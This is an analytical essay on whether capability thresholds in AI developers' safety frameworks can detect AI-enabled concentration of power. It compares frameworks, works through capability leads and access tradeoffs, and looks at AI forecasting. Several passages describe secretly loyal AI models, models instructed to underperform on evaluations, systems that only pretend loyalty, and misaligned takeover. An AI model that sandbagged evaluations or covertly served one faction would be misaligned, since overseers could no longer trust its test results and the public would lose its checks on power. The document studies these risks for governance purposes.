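# Whether capability thresholds can capture the risk that AI concentrates power

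## Capability thresholds and AI-enabled power concentration

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. METR, an organization that tests such models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating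 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025).

Nine of the twelve frameworks use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that call for specified safeguards once reached. Developers wrote these thresholds with dangers like engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks in mind. Some researchers now also worry that a person or small group could use broadly capable AI that only they have to gain power that nobody else can check.

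### How an if-then commitment works

The basic promise in a framework, called an if-then commitment, has the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place". Turning a worry into such a commitment takes several steps. Biological weapons are a good example because almost every framework covers them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a fairly concrete version.

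1. The developer describes a threat scenario. Suppose someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to kill a great many people and doesn't know how to make a weapon that would do it. An AI model fills in the missing expertise.
2. The developer works out which ability the model would need for the scenario to become much more likely. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the smallest set of capabilities that would open a given path to severe harm. Here the model would have to coach a novice through the whole job, which takes more than reciting textbook facts.
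3. The developer tests for that ability. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much novices gained from having the model, checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark.
4. The developer compares the results with a threshold that it wrote down beforehand. Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
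5. If the model reaches the threshold, the safeguards must be in place. Anthropic's include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges and block them), exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that constitute a trained model.

A developer that cannot get the safeguards ready is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

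Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the same twelve companies for the organization SaferAI, describe this if-then structure in terms taken from older high-risk industries. The "if" is a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for a level of risk. The "then" is a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Ideally, the developer also models how the harm would occur and uses that model to show that meeting the control indicator keeps the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Actual frameworks fall well short of this. On 65 weighted criteria, the median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words like "severe" that aren't tied to anything measurable. As a result, the company often has to use its own judgment to decide whether the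 "if" has come true.

Some models do reach capability thresholds, though. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. In September 2026 OpenAI put a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

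In the weapons example, the threat always comes from someone outside the company. Anthropic asks a developer at this threshold to argue that neither its products nor stolen model weights will make individual users and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer appears only as the party that applies the safeguards.

### Why abilities became the usual trigger

Developers could have tied their safeguards to something other than a model's capabilities. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compares the main options.

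A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to measure, and more computation has generally meant a more capable model, but the correlation is loose. Better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and many large models may have only benign abilities. The Forum would use compute as a first filter at most, which is roughly how several laws use training-compute cut-offs.

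A risk threshold limits the harm itself, expressed as a probability combined with a magnitude. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI doesn't yet have comparable data or well-understood failure modes, so any number would be uncertain. Somebody would also have to decide how many deaths or how much economic damage is tolerable in exchange for the benefits.

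To apply an outcome threshold, a developer identifies an outcome it regards as intolerable and scenarios that lead to it, then assesses whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta's framework is the main example. A company could list the overthrow of a government among its outcomes under this format, but Meta's outcomes concern cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

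Capability thresholds became the most common type as a compromise, because they are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds and easier to apply than risk estimates. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds used alone may miss context about how people would use a system after deployment. Missing that context is tolerable for pathogens, because the relevant ability is alarming in almost anyone's hands. It matters much more if the danger depends on who has the model and who doesn't.

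### Which dangers the frameworks cover

The table counts the threat models that METR listed for the twelve frameworks in December 2025, with Cohere's malware entry counted as a cyber risk.

| Danger | Frameworks (of 12) | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
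| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Concentration of power | 0 | None |

Several of the listed abilities, especially cyberattack and manipulation, would help someone who wanted to seize power. But no company had made the seizure or concentration of power a separate threat model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), existing frameworks tend to focus on a subset of risk domains. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks they haven't already identified, so the gap may not close by itself.

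A company may address risks that its framework leaves out. Anthropic, for example, says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But the if-then commitments are in the framework, so if it omits a danger, no threshold commits the company to respond to it.

The survey is a year old and companies revise these documents often, but its picture of OpenAI has held up so far. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which shows how its practices line up with Californian and European rules and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness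 Framework in response to a security breach and to Astra nearing the Critical cyber level.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to an exception. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared that part of the threshold met, based on models it expects to build.

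This entry has an unusual safeguard. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level show that even malicious insiders with the fullest access could not get significant help toward causing a catastrophe. It defines insiders as people with authorized access inside the company and explicitly includes the chief executive. It also notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the public product. The recommendation is a change of direction for Anthropic, which amended a footnote in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard then in force, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

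There are reasons not to make too much of it. The demand about insiders is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and since a rewrite in February 2026 Anthropic has said it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own, more modest plan is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior, including by insiders. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic also describes catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so it is unclear whether a quiet, orderly takeover by a few people would count.

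Another clause in the policy depends partly on a capability lead, the difference between one party's best system and the best that anyone else has. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic included this clause to avoid a race to the bottom on safety, and the policy treats the lead as something that gives the company time to be careful, not as a hazard.

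### What extreme power concentration means

"Power concentration" is a vague term that covers many familiar things. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs try to isolate the worst cases. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an actor has power to the extent that it can secure the outcomes it favors even when others resist. They define concentration as extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement then becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

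Acquisition can happen in several ways. A company or country might gain a lead in AI gradually, or suddenly once AI starts to improve AI. Someone might also suddenly take control of existing systems by hacking or force. Unequal access to chips and data centers can have a similar effect. Stead and Hobbs include cases that involve no secret or superior model, such as a government that adds AI to an already strong security apparatus, or a developer that sells to everybody and still captures nearly all of the economic gain.

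Disempowerment is the use of AI-enabled power against others. It could take the form of a coup, mass surveillance, large-scale loss of labor income, or control over what a population reads and believes. A supplier whose AI has become indispensable to governments could also dictate terms to them.

AI would have its largest effect on entrenchment. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and executives. Ordinary people have had leverage because leaders needed them to work, fight in the army and staff the government. If AI systems can do all of this, people lose that leverage. Even a ruler's death, which has fairly reliably led to political change in the past, might matter less if AI systems continued to pursue the ruler's aims.

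The definition separates extreme concentration from an ordinary monopoly, at least in theory. The AI industry is already very concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies have great power in their markets, but courts can still rule against them, legislatures can regulate them and rivals can try to catch up. Repressive governments also fall outside the definition as long as somebody can still bring them down, however much harm they do in the meantime.

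All three components are present only at the end, when a warning is no longer much use. A trigger would therefore have to work during acquisition, when the facts may look just like commercial success or a government modernizing its services.

Extreme power concentration also differs from takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a misaligned takeover all humans lose control, whereas in power concentration some human is in control and the AI may be doing exactly what that person wants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) stress in *AI-Enabled Coups* that solving alignment would not remove the danger, since a developer could align an AI to one person rather than to the good of society. One danger can also lead to the other, because a plotter might seize power with the help of systems that only pretend to be loyal, then lose it to them.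 But the loss-of-control entries in today's frameworks concern disobedient AI, so an AI that obediently helped someone seize power would not trigger them.

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors for a coup by a very small group. The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders, but a head of state who had replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer face that check. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its institution but covertly works for somebody else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. Such an AI could pass its loyalty on to the successors it helps build, until secretly loyal systems were running in the military. The third is exclusive access to AI capabilities that no rival, overseer or member of the public can match or use. This makes the other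 two worse, because a chief executive with sole use of the best AI systems for research could have them implant loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would miss. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three factors depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the day, and that the two kinds of loyalty mattered only once institutions like armies and governments had deployed such AI.

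A capability threshold seems well suited to parts of this risk. Davidson and colleagues think that abilities in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense would enable a coup, and developers already test for some of these. Loyalty and exclusivity are harder to include because they are relations between a system and people. A model's score on a planning test is the same whether one person commands the model or a billion people use it. It is therefore unclear whether a threshold based on what a model can do can capture a risk that depends on whom the model serves and who else has a similar one.

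## Why a test of a model's abilities can miss the danger of sole possession

A capability threshold works well against a danger when the harm depends on a specific skill, the likely culprit is outside the developer, more access means more harm, and the developer can reduce the harm by restricting access. Biological weapons roughly meet these conditions. Power concentration doesn't reliably meet any of them, and wider access can reduce the harm.

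### What thresholds take for granted

Developers test for an ability that someone trying to cause harm would need from the model. This works when the path to harm has a bottleneck. For example, a novice who wants to grow a pathogen needs particular laboratory knowledge, which a model either can or can't supply.

Somebody who wants to accumulate power has no comparable bottleneck. They would want help with strategy, legal research, lobbying, product design and finding allies, and companies already buy AI for most of these tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, compared an organization with the best AI to a company that has become ten or a hundred times larger while everyone else stays the same size. That kind of advantage is hard to put on a list of dangerous skills. Hacking and weapons design are specific enough to test, and both would help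 with a coup, but there are other ways to gain power.

The frameworks are also mostly built around a culprit who starts out weak. For biological and chemical weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a focus on AI that would let less-resourced people do what only a few well-resourced ones could do before. Tests like Anthropic's trials on novices follow from that focus. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who already have more resources than almost anyone. The danger from such people depends on how much stronger they are with the model than the people who might stop them are without it, which a trial on novices doesn't measure.

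The person who would misuse a model may even control how it is tested. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Once AI research is fully automated, a small group could build better models without involving anyone else. If a model were secretly loyal to them, they could also tell it to underperform on evaluations. A chief executive might therefore be able to lower a model's test results, which a terrorist seeking help with a bioweapon could not do.

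Wider access to a model usually means more harm when the danger is a weapon. If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack that the model makes possible, the chance that at least one of 1,000 users tries is about 0.1%. With a million users, it is about 63%. For *n* users who each have probability *q*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which rises with *n*.

When the risk is concentration of power, an additional user of AI can make everyone safer, because that user may be a rival company, an auditor or an opposition party. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the abilities that enable a coup, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, since different actors could keep each other in check. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson describes how this works when an elected leader gradually dismantles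 the checks on his own office. Such leaders and their opponents struggle for years, and either side can win. In Venezuela, the future autocrat spent time in jail before he won an election. If the leader's side has powerful AI and can deny it to the other side, the contest becomes much less even. That AI could decide the outcome even if it would seem quite ordinary a few years later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, describes responses that range from access restrictions to pauses in development or deployment. An access restriction keeps the model from outsiders and leaves it with the developer. That helps if the danger is a terrorist, but if the danger is the developer's own leadership, it is irrelevant at best and may increase their advantage over everyone else. A pause in deployment has the same problem, because the company can go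 on using the model internally. Only a pause in development keeps a new ability from everyone, including the developer, and only if it starts before the ability exists.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) identifies part of this gap. It observes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover what developers must do as capability rises but contain little about who downstream may obtain that capability. The paper proposes reusing the existing thresholds and evaluations to sort access into tiers. That would help decide what access each customer gets, but not whether the developer should have the most capable system to itself.

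### The same score in two different worlds

Suppose a developer tests its new model on a dangerous ability, and the model scores 80, above the threshold of 75 in the developer's framework.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 80 | 80 |
| Threshold | 75 | 75 |
| Does the trigger fire? | Yes | Yes |
| Other developers' systems | Four rivals score 78 to 82 | The next best scores 50 |
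| Lead over the best rival | −2 | 30 |
| Who can use AI at this level | The public | Nobody outside the developer |

In World A, the developer is one of five with similar models that anybody can use. If its leaders tried to use their model against the public, the public would have tools about as good. In World B, the leaders have a model that nobody else can match or examine. Most people worried about power concentration would find World B far more alarming, but the trigger is met in both worlds because it depends only on whether the model's score of 80 is at least 75.

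The trigger has different consequences in the two worlds. Suppose the developer responds in both by filtering dangerous requests, securing the model weights and delaying wider release. In World A this makes little difference to the balance of power, because a frustrated customer can go to one of the four rivals. In World B outsiders had no access to begin with, and the delay extends the period in which only the developer has the model.

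A threshold can also fail to trigger safeguards when it should. If the developer's model scores 70 and the next best scores 40, the lead is still 30 points, but the model is below the threshold. The example shows only that a lead can change a lot while the number in the trigger stays the same. It doesn't show that 30 points on a test is a measure of power, since a gap between 40 and 70 might matter much more or much less than one between 50 and 80.

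*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models as a baseline for risk. OpenAI's, for example, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer had a model at the same level without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's allowed weaker security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

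These frameworks can distinguish World A, where others have similar models, from World B, where one company has the only one, but they use the difference only to decide whether restrictions can be loosened. The company might be allowed to loosen them in World A but must keep the model tightly restricted in World B. That makes sense for weapons, because a dangerous model adds less risk if four others like it are already public. For power concentration, however, it means the rules require the tightest restrictions when one holder is furthest ahead.

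Meta's 2025 outcome threshold came closer to a test of exclusivity, because it depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. A model in World B would be much more likely to meet this condition than one in World A. But the condition tested whether the model was a unique tool for an attacker, and did not require anyone to assess whether it gave Meta a unique advantage.

Williams and colleagues also point out that companies can't easily make these comparisons. Developers struggle to evaluate even their own models, rivals may exaggerate or stay quiet, and the frameworks don't specify how a company would carry out the assessment. A trigger based on a capability lead would face much of the same difficulty.

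The if-then format allows a trigger based on sole possession. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) collects criticisms of the early frameworks, including that they omitted the causal pathways to catastrophe and the contexts in which people would deploy a model. He notes that the commitments companies made in Seoul allow them to define thresholds using deployment contexts. A company could therefore write a threshold for "a model at this level that only we can use". The twelve companies in METR's survey had chosen to write about other things.

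### How a few months can become a few years

World B may sound far-fetched when the leading companies are so close together. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. But as Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, goes on to explain, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in ability if AI enormously speeds up AI research. As a formula:

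**capability lead = calendar lead × pace of progress**

The calendar lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. The pace is the speed of improvement relative to recent years, where 1 is normal. Multiplying the two gives the lead in months of normal progress, so a three-month lead at nine times the normal pace is worth 27 months.

The figure of nine comes from a forecast that Davidson and colleagues cite. In 2025, Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. That is nine times the recent pace. The following example considers a rival that automates its own research four months after the leader and improves at the normal pace until then.

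| Months since the leader automated research | Leader's progress past that point | Rival's position | Gap, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The lead stays at four months throughout, but by the end the gap in ability is about as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released roughly three years apart. With a gap that large, the weaker model would not be much help against the stronger one.

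The rival stays 36 months behind if both companies then continue at the ninefold pace, or if both slow to the normal pace at the same moment. In the second case, it would need three years to reach the point where the leader slowed. The gap shrinks back to four months only if the leader slows first and the rival keeps up the fast pace until it reaches that point. The extreme lead could therefore be temporary or lasting, depending largely on what the leader does. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a frontrunner could prolong it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work.

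Delays in release work the same way. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2024 and released it that June. At the normal pace of progress, a delay of about three months left the public only slightly behind the company's staff. If progress were nine times faster, the same delay would leave the public behind by more than two years of progress at the normal pace, even if no rival company existed.

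The 40% figure is a forecast made before anyone had fully automated AI research, and it leaves a 60% chance that progress is slower. The formula also assumes that a rival has to do all the work itself, but in practice ideas spread and thieves may steal model weights. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so less wealthy groups can often match a frontier model one to two years later. That is not very reassuring at a ninefold pace, however, because even a one-year lag would equal nine years of progress at the usual pace.

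Some evidence now suggests that the pace of AI progress can change sharply. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models predicted text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four broader measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

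The sevenfold figure does not confirm the ninefold forecast. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. This seems plausible, and it would mean that much of the jump was one company catching up to where it should have been, so we could learn little from it about automated research. Whatever the cause, a company's pace can change severalfold within months without a rival's pace changing at the same time.

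The newest proposals for limiting AI progress use this measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their results on it and use them to inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how companies could adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A company alone at the frontier could keep that promise as easily as one with four close rivals. Common limits might still narrow leads as a side effect, since others could catch up while the leader waited at a limit. But Kaplan notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so two companies could look level on it while one was well ahead.

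### Access for no one, one, a few or many

Restricting access to a dangerous ability can raise the risk of a coup while lowering proliferation risk, the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries get hold of that ability. The question is then how much access there should be. The table follows Davidson and colleagues' comparison of the two risks.

| Who has access | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
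|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, but only if nobody can get around the guardrails | Low |
| One person or group | Very high | Low if security holds |
| A few independent, trusted bodies | Lower, because they can check each other | Limited if several of them monitor use |
| Everyone | Lowest | High for abilities like weapons design, negligible for most others |

Proliferation risk generally rises as access widens, so a developer who cares only about that risk should keep access as narrow as possible. But coup risk jumps when access goes from nobody to one holder, then falls as other independent holders join. Cutting access from everyone to a few trusted bodies adds a little coup risk but greatly reduces proliferation risk. Cutting it further, from a few to one, usually adds too much coup risk to justify the reduction in proliferation risk, because the few were already fairly well controlled and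 the single holder has nobody to check them.

The row of the table that looks safest, where no one can use the ability, is unstable. A company may decide that nobody should be able to use a model for hacking or weapons research, and train it to refuse. But its staff often have versions that don't refuse. OpenAI has written that models it uses only for research are trained to be helpful even where an answer would be unsafe. Technical staff also routinely retrain models, which can remove the guardrails. If only one person gets around the guardrails, that person alone can use the ability. This is why Davidson and colleagues consider it essential that nobody can circumvent them in this case.

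Counting the people with access also isn't enough. Ten officials who all take orders from the same president are closer to one holder than to ten. Several teams inside a single national AI project would pose a similar problem if no outside body had the expertise to audit them. Even holders with equal access to a model can differ in their ability to use it, because some can afford to run far more copies.

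Spreading access has drawbacks, even among careful institutions. Cotra considers keeping several AI companies at the same level, but finds that this conflicts with preventing a takeover by AI itself, because a tighter race leaves each company less time for safety work. She also thinks such parity would be hard to engineer precisely. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single, centralized project could reduce racing and make theft harder, though they think the risk of coups counts against it. How to share particular abilities is a question for rules about control, but the effect of "restrict access" depends on how widely access is shared to begin with and how far it is restricted.

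### The best defense of capability thresholds

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still reasonably reply that capability is a necessary condition for the danger, since nobody can use AI to take over a country if the AI isn't capable enough to help. We can therefore use a threshold to judge when to start worrying, though not whom to worry about.

People on the other side of the argument, including Davidson and colleagues, agree with the premise. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never improved beyond its current level, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not very much about the extreme kind.

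The approach also has practical advantages. A developer can test a model before releasing it, without having to guess at anyone's intentions. This is especially useful when the person under suspicion is the chief executive. A threshold set low enough would, in principle, be crossed before any dangerous case arose. It would also be crossed in many harmless cases, such as World A, but someone could then investigate who controls the model and how exclusively before deciding what to do.

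This seems right, but it would require several things that today's frameworks don't provide. The first step after the trigger would have to be checking who holds the model, whereas at present it is usually tightening access. Independent testers would also have to test the internal model as well as the public one.

The threshold is also hard to set, because the capability someone needs to gain power depends on what their opponents have. A system that scores 70 on a test might be enough to outmaneuver institutions whose best systems score 40, but useless against institutions whose best systems score 80. No single threshold therefore separates safe leads from dangerous ones, and a cautious developer would have to set it low enough for the most lopsided case it can imagine.

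A model crosses a capability threshold only once. Until then, the threshold is useful because we can infer that the danger hasn't arrived. Afterwards, it stays crossed whether there are still five evenly matched companies or four of them have collapsed. Any later rise or fall in the risk depends on who controls the models, which the threshold doesn't measure.

The defense is weaker against gradual concentration of power by lawful means. Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the United States still has elections, but the parties increasingly use AI systems from large technology companies to automate their choice of candidates, and the resulting candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Few people have jobs, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.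 This doesn't require a robot army, and people go along with it because they are getting richer.

It is unclear when a threshold should have been triggered, because the process draws on many moderate abilities that arrive at different times, and its speed depends on how fast institutions adopt them. Even historical cases without AI lack a clear date. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and that observers widely regarded it as authoritarian by 2020, but that it is unclear when a coup had happened.

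A company could gain power through economic growth alone. Davidson and colleagues mention this path, which they call "outgrowing the state", but set it aside without judging how plausible it is. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI keeps growing faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country's resources, perhaps without ever breaking a law. Suppose it starts with 1% of national output and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. It passes half of the total after about seven years. It could do this with the same model, or at least the same level of ability, throughout. A capability threshold might be triggered in or before the first year, but it would give no further warning over the next six years as the company's share grew to about half.

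Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state through incremental AI development, even without any single transformative advance in capabilities. They are concerned with humanity as a whole losing influence, which need not leave a few people in charge. But the same loss would remove ordinary people's leverage over whoever does end up in charge.

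*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress instead ran into crises and backlashes, people would have more chances to notice and react. But those chances would come from political events, which a test of the model wouldn't detect.

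A defender could also say that frameworks were never meant for slow processes. The Frontier Model Forum reserves them for risks whose impacts could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered", because developers may not get a warning in time. Competition law and elections are supposed to deal with slower problems. This is a fair division of labor as long as those institutions keep working. But a lawful concentration of power may weaken the institutions that would have to correct it, and it could become irreversible without being sudden. In that case, "when to start worrying" falls somewhere in a long period during which the model's test scores may hardly change.

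## Strategic planning as an indicator

Strategic planning is the ability to make good decisions over a long series of steps. Anyone who wants power that others would resist needs it to decide whom to bring in, what to offer them, when to move, and how to keep opponents from reacting until it is too late. Davidson and colleagues list it among the capabilities that enable coups, but it is the vaguest of them, which makes it awkward to use as a trigger.

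### What good planning would add to an attempt

Davidson and colleagues imagine a leader with sole use of a huge, highly skilled AI workforce. The leader could use it to form alliances, exploit legal loopholes and dismantle checks and balances while keeping plausible deniability.

Governments, for instance, often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack staff. An AI planner could find those powers for a leader, and cheap AI labor could exercise them, perhaps by enforcing neglected rules only against the leader's opponents. A chief executive could benefit from delay. Antitrust cases can take years, and blocking a political decision is often much easier than bringing one about. An executive with good advice could spread assets across subsidiaries and allies' companies and keep growing while the cases continued.

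Timing matters because coups often succeed by looking inevitable, which discourages people from opposing them. A plotter therefore has to predict what each officer expects the others to do. If the army uses AI systems, the plotter also has to know which of them would obey. Davidson and colleagues doubt that armies would deploy AI trained to take part in coups. They think armies are more likely to deploy systems whose training never included an order to join a coup, and which might or might not follow one. A plotter who could predict whether these systems would obey would run a much smaller risk.

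Good strategic advice could even create the intention to seize power. A leader might start to consider a coup only after a model without the public version's refusals advised that it was the best way to achieve the leader's goals.

Slightly better judgment can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. If twelve steps all have to go right and each has a 90% chance, the plan works about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At 95% per step, it works about 54% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and a plotter can often recover from a setback.

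Davidson and colleagues say it isn't clear how far AI will surpass humans at political strategy. In technology research, we can picture superhuman ability as a vast number of experts working very fast. Extra people add less in politics, so it is harder to say what a superhuman strategist could do or to define a threshold for one.

METR's list of the dangers covered by the twelve frameworks doesn't include strategic planning as such. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes fairly close, but running a political campaign is a different sort of work. A developer that wanted a threshold for strategic planning would first need a way to test for it.

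### Forecasting contests

A planner has to predict what other people will do, and researchers have measured AI forecasting more thoroughly than any other part of strategy. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal cup open to people and machines. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that shortly before the cup ended, AI agents held five of the top ten places, and the leading agent had about 661 points while the best human had 621. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

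Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The p-value is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

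On another test, ForecastBench, AI has probably matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores were collected once, in July 2024, from people who worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. That objection is fair for ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, where the professionals competed that same summer and the result was also close to a tie.

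If a developer had set its threshold for strategic planning at "forecasts as well as top humans", some AI systems would have crossed it, or come very close, in the summer of 2026, with no visible change in the balance of power. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such systems usually come from startups, which build specialized software around a model, and that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. The software seems to matter a lot. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best did. A developer that tested its model only without such software could therefore underestimate what a skilled user could do with it.

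Forecasting contests also don't test most of what someone plotting to take power does. Forecasters answer questions that someone else chose, typically ones like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Nobody at Tesla is trying to mislead the forecasters or will change plans because of their forecasts, and the forecasters never have to act on what they predict.

A plotter needs answers to questions like "if I dismiss this general, will the others resign?" Alexander calls these conditional questions and reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

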